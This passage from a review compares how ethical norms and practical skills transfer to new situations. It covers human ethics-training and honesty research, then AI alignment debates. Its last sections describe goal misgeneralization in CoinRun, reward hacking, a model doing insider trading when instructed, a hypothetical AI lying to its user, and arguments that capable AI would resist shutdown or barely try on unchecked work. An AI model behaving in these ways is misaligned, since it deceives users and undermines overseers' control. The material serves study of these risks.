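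The exercise did not increase the students' reported use of those strategies. Most of the 11 students interviewed about it thought it had made them more reflective, which is a good reason not to rely on participants' impressions of their own training. Students who had scored poorly before the course still showed gains six months later, but people with unusually low scores tend to do better on a second test even if they have learned nothing. None of these results comes from observed conduct, so they don't rule out an effect on what students did in the laboratory.

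If the Ghanaian reminders worked at all, they may have done more because they came with public recognition from senior officers and contact between trainees. Similarly, some research covered by *Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching* suggests that mentors influence their students' conduct, for better or worse, because students observe them over long periods.

### Why conduct improved

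Ethics training can improve conduct without changing anyone's values. People may learn rules they did not know, become more afraid of getting caught, or conclude from the training that their employer has become serious about misconduct. The reason for the improvement should affect whether it transfers. Someone who behaves well only because their employer seems to care may stop after changing jobs, while someone whose values have changed should continue to behave well.

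Better knowledge of the rules probably explains part of the result for investment advisers. An adviser who doesn't know when it is legal to hold a client's money can break the rule by accident. But Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the exam also affected advisers' ideas of acceptable conduct. Those who had passed the ethics-heavy exam were more likely to leave employers involved in scandals, such as Wells Fargo after the public learned that it had opened millions of fake accounts. Knowing rules such as the record-keeping requirements is unlikely to have made them leave. Their departures also predicted scandals in the following year, which suggests that some of them had noticed the problem early.

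Advisers might leave a disgraced bank out of self-interest, because they don't want it on their résumés. In a statement from MIT Sloan, Sutherland says that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and feel more psychological discomfort about misconduct. The first of these effects is close to fear of detection, and the adviser study cannot easily separate the two.

Fear of punishment is a poor explanation for the results of the coin game and the students' lunch choices, because nobody could tell whether an individual officer had lied and students faced no penalty for ordering chicken. Knowledge of rules doesn't explain these results either, because no rule forbade chicken and the officers surely knew whether their reports were accurate. In phishing tests, however, warnings about consequences worked as well as training, so fear or a simple reminder may account for most of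 training's small benefit.

The American police are the most likely to have responded to a signal from their employer, because they received different orders along with the course. In Ghana, the head of the police invited officers to the training by letter, which they may also have taken as a sign that integrity now mattered. If that message had spread, untrained officers in the same districts might have improved in the coin game too, but overall they did not. However, in an exploratory analysis, untrained officers were less likely to report high numbers where more of their colleagues had taken the course. The adviser study largely avoids this problem because regulators, not employers, designed the exam, and the study compared people at the same firm.

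People may also care about what their peers will do. In an experiment cited by Harris and colleagues, integrity training made Ukrainian law students less willing to facilitate bribes only if they learned that most of their peers had taken it too. Such an effect would transfer badly to a workplace where nobody else had taken the course.

The coin game and the meat studies are therefore the best remaining evidence for changed values. But even in the meat studies, a student who already disapproved of factory farming might only have started to remember it at lunch. Researchers could test this by putting a short reminder on the menu for both groups. If the reminder made the untrained group's purchases match the trained group's, the class had mainly changed what students noticed.

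### Near and far transfer

The studies differ greatly in how far people had to transfer what they had learned. The table gives a rough rating on each of Barnett and Ceci's six context dimensions.

| Training and later conduct | Knowledge domain | Physical | Temporal | Functional | Social | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser exam, then misconduct records (Kowaleski and colleagues) | Near | Far | Far | Far | Far | Far |
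| Procedural-justice course, then street patrols (Weisburd and colleagues) | Near | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Near |
| Integrity training, then traffic cases (Harris and colleagues) | Near | Medium | Near | Far | Far | Medium |
| Integrity training, then the coin game (Harris and colleagues) | Far | Far | Far | Far | Far | Far |
| Class on meat, then lunch (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | Near | Medium | Near | Far | Medium | Far |
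| Phishing page, then later emails (Ho and colleagues) | Near | Near | Near | Near | Near | Near |

Only the coin game is far from the training on every dimension, including subject matter. A course about policing and bribes seems to have made officers more honest when reporting coin tosses by telephone nearly two years later. This is the strongest evidence here for far transfer of a norm, although it comes from one trial and is statistically fragile. The best-controlled studies of cognitive training find almost no far transfer of skills. But the comparison somewhat favours the norm, since a principle such as "don't lie for money" applies directly to a coin toss, while chess gives little direct help with algebra.

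The adviser study shows transfer across years and from an exam to real business, but only within the subject of the exam. The meat studies show transfer from a classroom discussion to a purchase on the same topic within the same term. Police fairness on patrol is an example of near transfer, because the course covered the same streets and let officers practise the conversations.

How much the new situation resembled the old one does not explain which training worked. For norms, who is watching and what people stand to gain may matter more. The phishing emails arrived in the same inbox as the emails that had triggered the training, yet the effect was tiny, perhaps because nothing marked them as a test and most people had barely looked at the training. In Ghana, officers' honesty lasted longer in the coin game than at the roadside, even though the roadside was more familiar. An officer playing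 the game is alone, with no impatient superior, and needs only a moment to turn down an extra 10 cedis, whereas the temptation at the roadside returns every day.

These ratings were made with the results already known, so they can't properly test that idea. The studies also provide little evidence about the accountant's situation, in which somebody takes a norm to a new employer. The adviser data could help, because advisers change firms. The most relevant estimate would cover only advisers who had moved since taking the exam.

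### The missing skill comparison

None of these studies allows a comparison of transfer ratios for a norm and a skill in the same people. Most were designed to find out whether ethics training works, for which an untrained comparison group is enough. To make the comparison, researchers would have to teach the same people both a norm and a skill, measure how much they learned of each, and then observe how they applied each on the job.

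The available records make this comparison harder. A public database lists financial misconduct, but good advice is much harder to count. Other outcomes reflect both norms and skills. Traffic officers in Accra, for example, might file more cases because they refuse bribes, work harder or have become better at handling angry drivers.

One result from Ghana hints at a difference between teaching ethics and teaching skills. Among officers who had not joined the police to serve the community, the training improved attitudes toward citizens but not values. Harris and colleagues suggest that practical lessons in dealing with people can help even officers who lack that motivation. If so, the skill-like part of the course helped officers whom the norm did not affect. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the officers who had joined to serve already got on better with citizens,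 so they had less room to improve.

The phishing trial is arguably a test of a skill. Nobody gains by clicking on a harmful link, so a click usually means that someone missed the danger. Many studies have found that soon after training, people do better on security quizzes or at picking fake emails out of a set. Most of that benefit seems to disappear in a real inbox, where nobody has told them to look for fakes. It is therefore unfair to compare how well people follow norms in the field with how well they perform skills on a quiz.

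Skill training can also improve conduct directly. Harris and colleagues cite a Chicago study in which training police in situational decision-making reduced the use of force and discretionary arrests. The procedural-justice course also reduced arrests, but the two studies involved different officers, cities and courses, so they do not show which kind of lesson transferred better.

The 2010 exam change came closest to a matched comparison, because it reduced the ethics content and increased the technical content for the same people at the same time. Sutherland acknowledges that advisers who took the new exam may give their clients better recommendations, which the study did not assess. Researchers with access to clients' portfolios could check whether these advisers chose better-diversified investments or lower fees. They would also need advisers' scores on comparable questions from each part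 of the exam, to measure how much technical knowledge the change added and how much ethics knowledge it removed. They could then calculate how much of each difference carried over into advisers' work.

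## Laboratory studies of moral consistency across situations

The field studies mostly recorded one or two kinds of conduct, so they can't show whether an accountant who refuses to falsify a report will also disclose a sister's bid for a contract. In a laboratory, researchers can tempt the same people in several ways in one afternoon. Some researchers only measure how well honesty in one task predicts honesty in another. Others test transfer by inducing good behaviour in one task and checking whether it changes behaviour in the next.

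### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the honesty of nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren and published the results as *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928–1930). The children did not know what the tests were for. In one test, they marked their own schoolwork with an answer key, after the researchers had secretly recorded their original answers. In another, they tried to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so difficult that a high score meant they had peeped. Other tests gave them a chance to keep coins from a puzzle or exaggerate their results in an athletic contest.

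Hartshorne and May found that children who cheated on one test were often honest on another. The average correlation between different kinds of test was about 0.23, compared with around 0.7 between tests that all involved copying from an answer key. They concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations, not a general trait.

Suppose half of all accountants would refuse an improper request when working for a supermarket, half would refuse one when working for a hospital, and the correlation between the two is 0.23. Of those who refused at the supermarket, 61.5% would refuse at the hospital, compared with 38.5% of those who had given in. The hospital could treat a candidate's record as weak evidence, but could not rely on it.

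The amount of supervision could matter far more. Time's *Cheater Children* describes tests that May ran on 245 children at a Manhattan public school. When teachers watched closely, 3% of the children cheated, compared with 80% when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

### Adding up many acts

Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983), in *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity*, argued that psychologists had drawn the wrong conclusion from low correlations like 0.23. A single act is a poor measure of a disposition, just as a single question is a poor measure of mathematical ability. A child may leave the answer key alone because the test was easy, or keep a coin because a friend did. When researchers add up many acts, these chance influences tend to cancel out.

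The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If single acts have an average correlation of r, then the correlation between the total of k acts and the total of another k similar acts is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine tests of honesty and an r of 0.23, R = (9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 2.07 / 2.84 ≈ 0.73. So a child's total on nine tests would predict the total on nine others fairly well, even though one test predicts another only weakly.

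To see why, suppose that a stable disposition accounts for 23% of the variation in each act, and unrelated accidents for the other 77%. The disposition affects all nine acts in the same direction, so its contribution to the variation in the total is multiplied by nine squared, giving 81 × 0.23 = 18.6. The accidents are independent of one another, so their contribution is multiplied only by nine, giving 9 × 0.77 = 6.9. The disposition then accounts for 18.6 / 25.5, or 73%, of the variation in the total.

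Hartshorne and May's correlations are therefore compatible with a stable disposition to be honest. But evidence that predicts someone's average conduct well can still predict their next act poorly. With the same numbers, the total of nine past acts would have a correlation of only 0.41 with a single new act. Even perfect knowledge of the disposition would raise the correlation only to √0.23, or 0.48. Evidence of past honesty would therefore reassure an employer much less about the risk of one very large fraud than about the average honesty of a hundred expense claims.

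The formula also does not apply to situations unlike those in the tests. Nine tests of copying from an answer key, with an r of 0.7, would give an R of 0.95, but we would mainly learn who copies from answer keys. Similarly, an accountant's long record of honesty at the supermarket is good evidence that they will be honest there, but weaker evidence that they will be honest at the hospital.

### Laboratory cheating and real misconduct

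Laboratory tests of honesty are more useful if people who cheat on them also misbehave elsewhere. Cohn and Maréchal (2018), in *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, tested whether they do among middle- and high-school students. In two Swiss schools, 162 students each tossed ten half-franc coins behind a partition, with no teacher in the room, and could keep every coin they reported as heads. Honest students would have kept about half of the coins, but these students kept 62.8%. That is the share expected if they kept about 26% of the coins regardless of the toss and reported the rest honestly (0.26 + 0.74 / 2 ≈ 0.63).

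Teachers separately rated how often each student disrupted class, missed homework or was absent. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and cognitive ability, Cohn and Maréchal estimated that students who took all ten coins scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on an index of misconduct than those who took five. Few students differ by as many as five coins, however. Adding the number of coins to the statistical model raised the share of the variation in misconduct it explained from 31% to only 33%. Chance probably weakens the measured relationship, since about one honest student in 18 will toss eight or more heads.

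Cohn and Maréchal describe similar results from very different groups. Indian government nurses who cheated more in a dice game came to work less often. Prisoners who claimed more from coin tosses broke more prison rules, and public-transport passengers without a valid ticket were more likely to be fully dishonest in a dice game. In other studies, people who cheated in the laboratory were less likely to report an accidental overpayment and more likely to water down the milk they sold.

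These studies found that people who were less honest in one setting tended to be less honest in another, which gives some reason to take the Ghanaian police officers' coin game seriously as a sign of how honest they were. But none of the studies changed anybody's honesty, so they don't show that training which makes officers more honest in the game will also make them more honest at the roadside.

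### From one game to another

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, did change people's behaviour, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate (4 units each in this experiment) than if they both defect (1 unit each).

The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two versions. In the cooperative version, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 5, and after every round the players had a 7 in 8 chance of playing each other again. Players did better by cooperating because a partner could retaliate. In the other version, defecting on a cooperator earned 6, and the chance of another round was only 1 in 8. A player who defected gained 2 units immediately and risked losing, on average, less than half a unit in later rounds.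 As intended, players learned to cooperate in the first version and to defect in the second.

After about 50 rounds, the 96 players played several one-off games with anonymous partners, in which nobody could reward or retaliate later. In one, they decided how much of a sum of money to give to a passive stranger. Those who had got used to cooperation gave 22.7% on average, compared with 9.5% for those who had got used to defection.

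To test whether the players had assumed that strangers were as kind or selfish as their earlier partners, Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans and told them that the recipient had not played the earlier games. Players from the cooperative version still gave more, 27.4% compared with 16.5%. In another experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative version were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness towards others.

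This is good evidence that a norm can carry over to a task with different rules, even when following it no longer pays. However, the new games came minutes later and were still about sharing money. The study also had no neutral group, so some or all of the difference could come from defection making people less generous.

The effect appeared mainly among people who missed at least one of three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. It was not statistically significant among the 31 who got all three right. Peysakhovich and Rand think that people carry cooperation over as a habit, and that those who stop to think realize that the new game doesn't reward it. This resembles Perkins and Salomon's "low road" transfer, in which familiar conditions trigger a practised response. An accountant whose honesty is this kind of habit might stay honest at the hospital until they stop to think and realize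 that nobody there checks the grant accounts.

Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017), in *From good institutions to generous citizens*, extended the idea to groups where a central authority could punish people who contributed too little. People who had played under an effective authority later gave more to strangers but were no more willing to punish selfishness. The effect on generosity therefore has better support than the effect on enforcing norms.

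### Spillover between environmental acts

Two good deeds usually have less in common than two games about money. Environmental researchers study whether people who start doing one thing for the environment, such as saving energy at home, then do others, such as saving water, which they call spillover.

*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) pooled 77 effects from interventions that had changed a first behaviour. The average effect was 0.17 standard deviations on people's intentions to do something else for the environment, −0.03 on what they actually did, and −0.01 on their support for environmental policies. Spillover was most likely to be positive when the two behaviours were similar and when the intervention appealed to people's own values or interests rather than outside rewards.

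*More green than gray?* by Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), a later analysis of 38 studies with 26,613 participants, found much the same. The effect was 0.15 on intentions (95% interval −0.01 to 0.31) and 0.01 on other behaviour (−0.13 to 0.16). Except for experiments that reminded people of past behaviour, the analysis included only interventions that had significantly increased the behaviour or intention they targeted, so the missing effect on other behaviour was mostly due to a lack of transfer rather than a failure to learn.

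The gap between intentions and behaviour is another reason for caution about ethics courses that researchers have evaluated only with written answers.

These results may underestimate how well norms transfer when people learn them as principles. Someone who recycles because the council provides a bin may not have learned an environmental norm. Geiger and colleagues found that spillover was more positive when interventions explained why a behaviour mattered, supported people's freedom to choose and avoided financial incentives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, cooperation carried over even though players had learned it because it earned them money. Habit was enough there because players went straight from one decision about sharing money to another. A person who has learned to save energy needs some reason to connect it with buying different food.

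### Does a good act license a bad one?

Doing something good could also make people behave worse afterwards. According to the theory of moral licensing, people feel that a good deed has earned them some leeway, or has proved that they are good. In Monin and Miller's original 2001 study, people who first had a chance to show they were not prejudiced were more likely to make a discriminatory choice in a hypothetical hiring decision.

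If licensing is common, ethics training could backfire. After a day of refusing bribes in role plays, the accountant might feel virtuous enough to overlook the sister's bid. This would fit the suggestion that some research-ethics courses made students complacent.

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) pooled 91 studies and found an average licensing effect of 0.31, but published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) applied two corrections for missing studies. One reduced the estimate to 0.18 and the other to −0.05.

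Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, avoided the problem of missing studies by running new ones. They randomly selected experiments from the published research and repeated them online with about two and a half times as many participants. Of the original findings, 73% had shown licensing and 4% had shown consistency, where one good act led to another. Of the 25 new results, 8% showed licensing, 20% showed consistency and 72% showed no clear effect. One of the two licensing results was only marginally significant.

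Licensing may still occur when other people are watching. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues analysed 115 experiments. After correcting for publication bias, they found an effect of 0.51 when someone observed the participants and −0.01 when nobody did. This suggests that people use good deeds to protect their reputation rather than to quiet their conscience. It may also explain why Donnelly and colleagues found so little licensing, since online participants usually have no audience. If the reputation explanation is right, a good deed might make the accountant less careful in front of colleagues who know about it, but it shouldn't increase secret fraud.

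The broadest analysis, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), covers 217 effects from 31,242 participants in studies of both licensing and consistency. The overall effect was 0.04 in the direction of licensing, which was not statistically significant. In studies that gave people a chance to do something bad, such as cheating, the licensing effect was 0.25, but one correction for missing studies reduced it to about zero.

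The clearest evidence of consistency came from "foot-in-the-door" studies, in which researchers ask people for a small favour and then a larger one. For example, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to donate blood. The average effect was 0.44 towards consistency. However, the samples in these studies averaged only about 90 people, and someone who has just agreed to one request may find it awkward to refuse the next.

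The table compares the effects on intentions or imagined choices with those on real acts. Positive numbers mean that one good act made others more likely.

| Analysis | Intentions or imagined choices | Real acts |
|---|---|---|
| Maki and colleagues | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| Geiger and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Ferguson and colleagues | −0.07 | About 0 |

All three analyses found almost no average effect on real acts, so a single good act doesn't seem to make people much better or much worse. However, the average hides the foot-in-the-door effect. Ferguson and colleagues also included only studies that measured both acts in the same session, so their analysis can't show whether small effects build up over months.

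### Why consistency is not transfer

Cognitive abilities are more consistent than honesty, though perhaps by less than it appears. Cohn and Maréchal had their students name as many animals as possible in 90 seconds and match symbols to digits. Scores on these two short cognitive tests correlated at 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for Hartshorne and May's honesty tests. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the combined score from two or three honesty tests would be about as consistent as the score from one of these cognitive tests.

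But each cognitive test score adds up many responses, with students naming 20 animals and matching 43 symbols on average, whereas keeping a coin from a puzzle is a single act. The students were also between 12 and 20 years old, and older students may do better on both cognitive tests, which would raise the correlation between them. A fairer comparison would use equally long tests of honesty and ability in children of the same age.

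Even a fair comparison would not show whether norms or skills transfer better after training. Cognitive abilities correlate with one another, yet training one produces almost no far transfer to others. They may correlate because of genes, health or years of schooling, none of which change when someone practises a task such as naming animals.

Environmental behaviour shows the same pattern. Ciocîrlan, Baird and Rowe (2025), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Relationships between Pro-Environmental Behaviours*, found an average correlation of 0.16 across 26 studies. The correlation was 0.24 between different ways of saving energy, but only 0.11 between saving energy and civic action. Ciocîrlan and colleagues suggest that an underlying factor may connect these behaviours, and that interventions could change several at once by targeting it. This is possible, but the interventions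 in Geiger and colleagues' analysis changed one behaviour and had almost no effect on others. People who already care about the environment may both recycle and take the bus, while a campaign that persuades other people to recycle may not change how they travel.

Brief attempts to change honesty can also fail even when people behave consistently. *Does "feeling right" make us act right?*, from Aarhus University, describes three studies with 3,150 participants in which researchers tried to replicate earlier findings that moral conduct depends on whether people pursue a goal in a way that feels right to them. Trying to change this feeling made no difference to people's conduct, which remained in line with their scores on moral character questionnaires.

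A low correlation doesn't rule out transfer either, because it measures whether the same people behave better in both situations, not how well people behave on average. Suppose an ethics course cuts accountants' violations from 50% to 10% at both the supermarket and the hospital. The transfer ratio is 40 / 40, or 1, even if different accountants commit the remaining violations at each place.

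## Arguments over whether values or capabilities generalize further in AI

AI researchers were arguing about norms and skills in machines well before they had many experiments to draw on. They usually ask whether "capabilities generalize further than alignment", where "generalize" means transfer to new situations. Capabilities are roughly a model's skills. Alignment is the match between what a model tries to do and what its developers want, so it covers norms as well as broader goals. If capabilities generalize further, a model in an unfamiliar situation will tend to stay competent but stop doing what its developers intended.

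### The case for capabilities

The best-known argument for this view dates from 2022. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, expects that some AI will eventually master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, much as humans built rockets although evolution never selected anyone for rocketry. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and predicts that the good behaviour developers instilled earlier will not survive it. His argument has roughly four premises:

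1. When an AI works in a new field, false beliefs and bad plans lead to failures, and the failures help to correct them.
2. The corrections are much the same whatever the AI is trying to achieve, because accurate beliefs and workable plans help with almost any goal.
3. Nothing comparable corrects the goal itself. An AI with the wrong goal can understand the field perfectly and succeed at everything it tries.
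4. A more capable AI is more likely to find that limits from its training, such as accepting shutdown, get in the way of its goal.

The first three premises imply that alignment will fall behind capabilities, and the fourth implies that it may get worse.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the AI company Goodfire, makes a similar argument about everyday work that doesn't depend on a sudden leap. Suppose a quirk in the training data has taught a model that the answers to logarithm problems almost always start with 2. When the model later simulates a bridge in a storm, the results make no sense, so it finds the error and stops trusting the rule. Suppose flawed training has also given it a tendency to make users psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this tendency, but whether it tries to change depends on the values it already has. A model could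 learn to value whatever its developers want it to value, but they would first have to instil that value.

The same essay argues that mistakes in training do less damage to capabilities than to values. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data still learns something useful. But if the people grading a model's answers prefer agreeable ones to sincere ones, training will favour agreeable models. This second problem is already present in training, so in terms of the transfer ratio it is a failure to learn rather than a failure to transfer.

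The argument closely resembles the earlier one about unequal feedback on the accountant's skills and norms, and it has the same weakness, because some bad conduct does bring complaints and some skilled work goes unchecked. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that seem to barely try on writing and conceptual tasks that are hard to check. That is one user's impression, but it suggests that whether the work can be checked may matter more than whether the lesson was a norm or a skill.

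### What evolution shows

Soares's main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on the most copies of their genes, and it gave them desires for things such as food and sex, which usually led to surviving children. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetics, they invented condoms instead of adopting gene-copying as their goal. The Goodfire essay adds that people do correct inherited responses that hinder them. A student whose adrenaline spikes during a mathematics test will try to calm down in order to pass, but few people try to correct a desire for sex that no longer produces children.

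Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that the human leap in ability happened for reasons peculiar to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die, and selection then changes the next generation's genes only slightly. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, their abilities grew very fast. AI training doesn't throw away its results like this, so there is less reason to expect a similar jump. This is a good objection to the claim that the left turn would be sudden, but it is less relevant to whether goals would generalize as far as abilities.

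A different objection concerns goals. Developers can describe the values they want, test for them and train again, whereas evolution had no way to convey the idea of genetic fitness to people or check whether they had understood it. Soares accepts that people who foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did, but he doubts that current methods are good enough. Some also dispute what evolution's "goal" was. If it was for people to eat, gain status and raise children, most people are still doing fairly well at it.

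### The case for values

Optimists point out that judging is often easier than doing. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and many patients can tell that a hospital is badly run although few of them could run it. Developers often train a "reward model", which predicts how highly people would rate another model's answers. It can be a small addition to a large language model, which suggests that judging an answer takes little beyond the ability to understand it.

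Language models can also learn about human values before value training begins, because people discuss right and wrong in many settings, including novels, court judgments and advice columns. Value training may then only need to direct the model towards values it has already learned about. That would be cheap compared with the original training. Fine-tuning GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarize text cost thousands of dollars, while its original training cost millions.

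Some evidence suggests that training on text about AI behaviour affects how models act as well as what they know. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained fairly small language models on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and some of the difference remained after later training.

A third argument is that uncertainty about values is easier to handle than uncertainty about skills. A model that isn't sure whether an action is acceptable can assume it is bad and not act, but it has to experiment if it isn't sure how to repair a payroll system. However, caution can also be a mistake, as when an accountant refuses to adjust any report.

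None of this quite establishes that values generalize further. A model can learn a task easily in one setting and still fail at it in another. A reward model may be accurate on ordinary reports but overrate some unusual ones, and a model trained to score highly will tend to produce the overrated ones. Optimists acknowledge this danger. In 2024 they could also argue that capabilities were the harder part because AI agents did so badly on long tasks, but agents have improved so much since then that this argument is now weak.

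The table lists some of the main shorter arguments for expecting capabilities to generalize further than values, each with a reply.

| Reason to expect capabilities to go further | Reply |
|---|---|
| General competence may follow simple principles, while human values are complicated, so training finds competence first | A model doesn't have to work out human values from scratch. It only needs to refer to what it has already learned about them |
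| The world gives constant feedback on beliefs and plans, while people give patchy feedback on goals | Human feedback changes models too, and developers can collect more of it with help from AI |
| A correction is an obstacle to whatever an AI is trying to do, so a capable planner will tend to resist it | An AI may be very capable without pursuing any single goal relentlessly, as most people are |
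| Companies earn more from better capabilities, so they will put more effort into them | Customers also want models that follow instructions, and some methods improve both |
| Methods that work on weak models may fail when abilities jump | If abilities grow gradually, developers can test and repair their methods on each new model |

The disagreement about feedback matters most here, because developers can fix the other problems as they arise only if people notice when something has gone wrong. Pessimists point out that people often misjudge outcomes even in hindsight, and that a capable model could mislead them. Optimists reply that people are inconsistent mainly about borderline cases, and would reliably object to a plan that killed large numbers of people. That seems right if people understand what the plan would do, but with a very capable model, they may not understand it.

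### Knowing a value and acting on it

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "alignment". Optimists often mean a model's ability to understand and judge values, while Soares means what the model tries to achieve. He expects models to understand values well. He imagines an AI, built by a company called OpenMind, that learns to answer moral questions as well as any others, and says in advance that this would not reassure him. The optimists' best evidence, that language models understand human values well, therefore does little to weaken his argument.

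*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which the two meanings differ. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI learns to arrange a woman's social life, which mostly means booking restaurants. When the pandemic begins, the AI knows that she would prefer video calls, but it books a restaurant anyway and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. In Perkins and Salomon's terms, the AI detects that her preferences matter and connects them to the new situation, but does not elect to act on them.

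However, some bad conduct by models may be due to unclear instructions. The optimistic essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* discusses an experiment in which a model had an opportunity for insider trading. When the instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, the rate of insider trading fell to nearly 0%. The essay concludes that the model had been balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and complied once the instructions made clear which mattered more.

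This is reassuring for anyone who can write the right instructions in advance. But instructions that strongly encouraged the behaviour raised the rate to nearly 100%, so the model seems to have had a norm of following instructions and only a weak norm against insider trading. Spelling out the prohibition is also like adding a line about family ties to the hospital's scoring sheet, and a norm that works only when someone restates it has only partly transferred.

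The two sides also tend to imagine different kinds of AI. Optimists usually picture something like today's language models, which people train, test and correct before each release. Many pessimists picture an AI that keeps learning by itself and develops ideas its developers have never seen. The first kind of AI continues to get human feedback on its goals. The second kind stops getting that feedback, but it still corrects its beliefs using what it observes. Each side could therefore be right about the kind of AI it has in mind.

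Finally, the two sides address different stages of the process. Someone who wants to cure a disease will know what to use a new microscope for long before learning how to operate it. In that sense, values generalize further than capabilities. But the example assumes that the person already has the right goal. Pessimists doubt that training will instil the intended goal, and they cite evolution as a process that instilled a different one.

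### CoinRun

The first experimental demonstrations came from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right during training.

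The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, and define it using two reward functions. R is the intended reward (getting the coin) and R′ is a different one (reaching the right-hand end):

- In training, the agent scores well on both R and R′, because the coin is at the right-hand end.
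- In the new levels, the agent still scores well on R′ but badly on R.

The definition does not require the agent to have anything like a desire, and it separates this failure from ordinary incompetence. Shah and colleagues give an example of each from another game, in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong route, the agent followed that partner competently and collected one penalty after another. It could observe the penalties but had not learned to use them as feedback.

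Counting coins alone would have hidden most of the problem in CoinRun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the new levels. Suppose it had got 98% of the coins in training, and that an untrained agent would have got 3% in either kind of level. The transfer ratio would then be:

T = (59 − 3) / (98 − 3) ≈ 0.59

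That is about the same as the ratio for a typical workplace skill. But a simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin in 55.5% of the same levels. The trained agent did only 3.6 points better, perhaps because it was better at avoiding monsters. The researchers also saw it jump against the right-hand wall while a coin lay behind it. A norm can likewise appear to transfer because some other habit produces the same behaviour, so a fair test needs to compare the model with one that has only that habit.

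The failure was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. The baseball team's mixed-order practice similarly included a choice that mattered later. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, tested a proprietary algorithm. They let their agent look at some of the new levels without any reward, and the algorithm produced two guesses about the goal. A person chose one, and after further training on it, the agent got 71.7% of the coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports progress with a method that automatically searches for training levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal does badly in levels where its goal conflicts with the intended one, so the method tends to find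 those levels.

Such fixes require developers to include the right kind of variety. Langosco and colleagues' levels already varied widely in layout and obstacles, but not in where the coin was. Developers can't vary everything, and a model's training may contain many regularities they have never noticed.

CoinRun also provides a little evidence on whether judging generalizes better than doing. One component of the agent chose its moves, and another, the "critic", estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were high near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So the critic had also learned the wrong goal, and a different one from the component that chose the moves. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic rated the spot beside the wall more highly.

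### What CoinRun does not show about language models

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all, so the agent probably had no concept of a coin. It was more like an accountant who has never heard of conflicts of interest than one who hides a sister's bid. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about honesty before anyone trains it to be honest. CoinRun shows that training can produce skill without the intended goal, but it does not show that a model which understands a value will fail to act on it.

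Similar mistakes occur in language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities that it had to ask about. Given a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in one training set was A, and the model learned to favour that position. Both cases resemble CoinRun more than ethical training, because nothing in the training favoured the intended rule over the simpler one.

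Shah and colleagues offer only one possible case of a moral norm failing to transfer. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Its training may have included few harmful requests, in which case always giving an informative answer would have worked nearly every time. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, which would make this a failure of training rather than of transfer.

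These demonstrations also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers designed many of them to produce it.

### What findings about people can contribute

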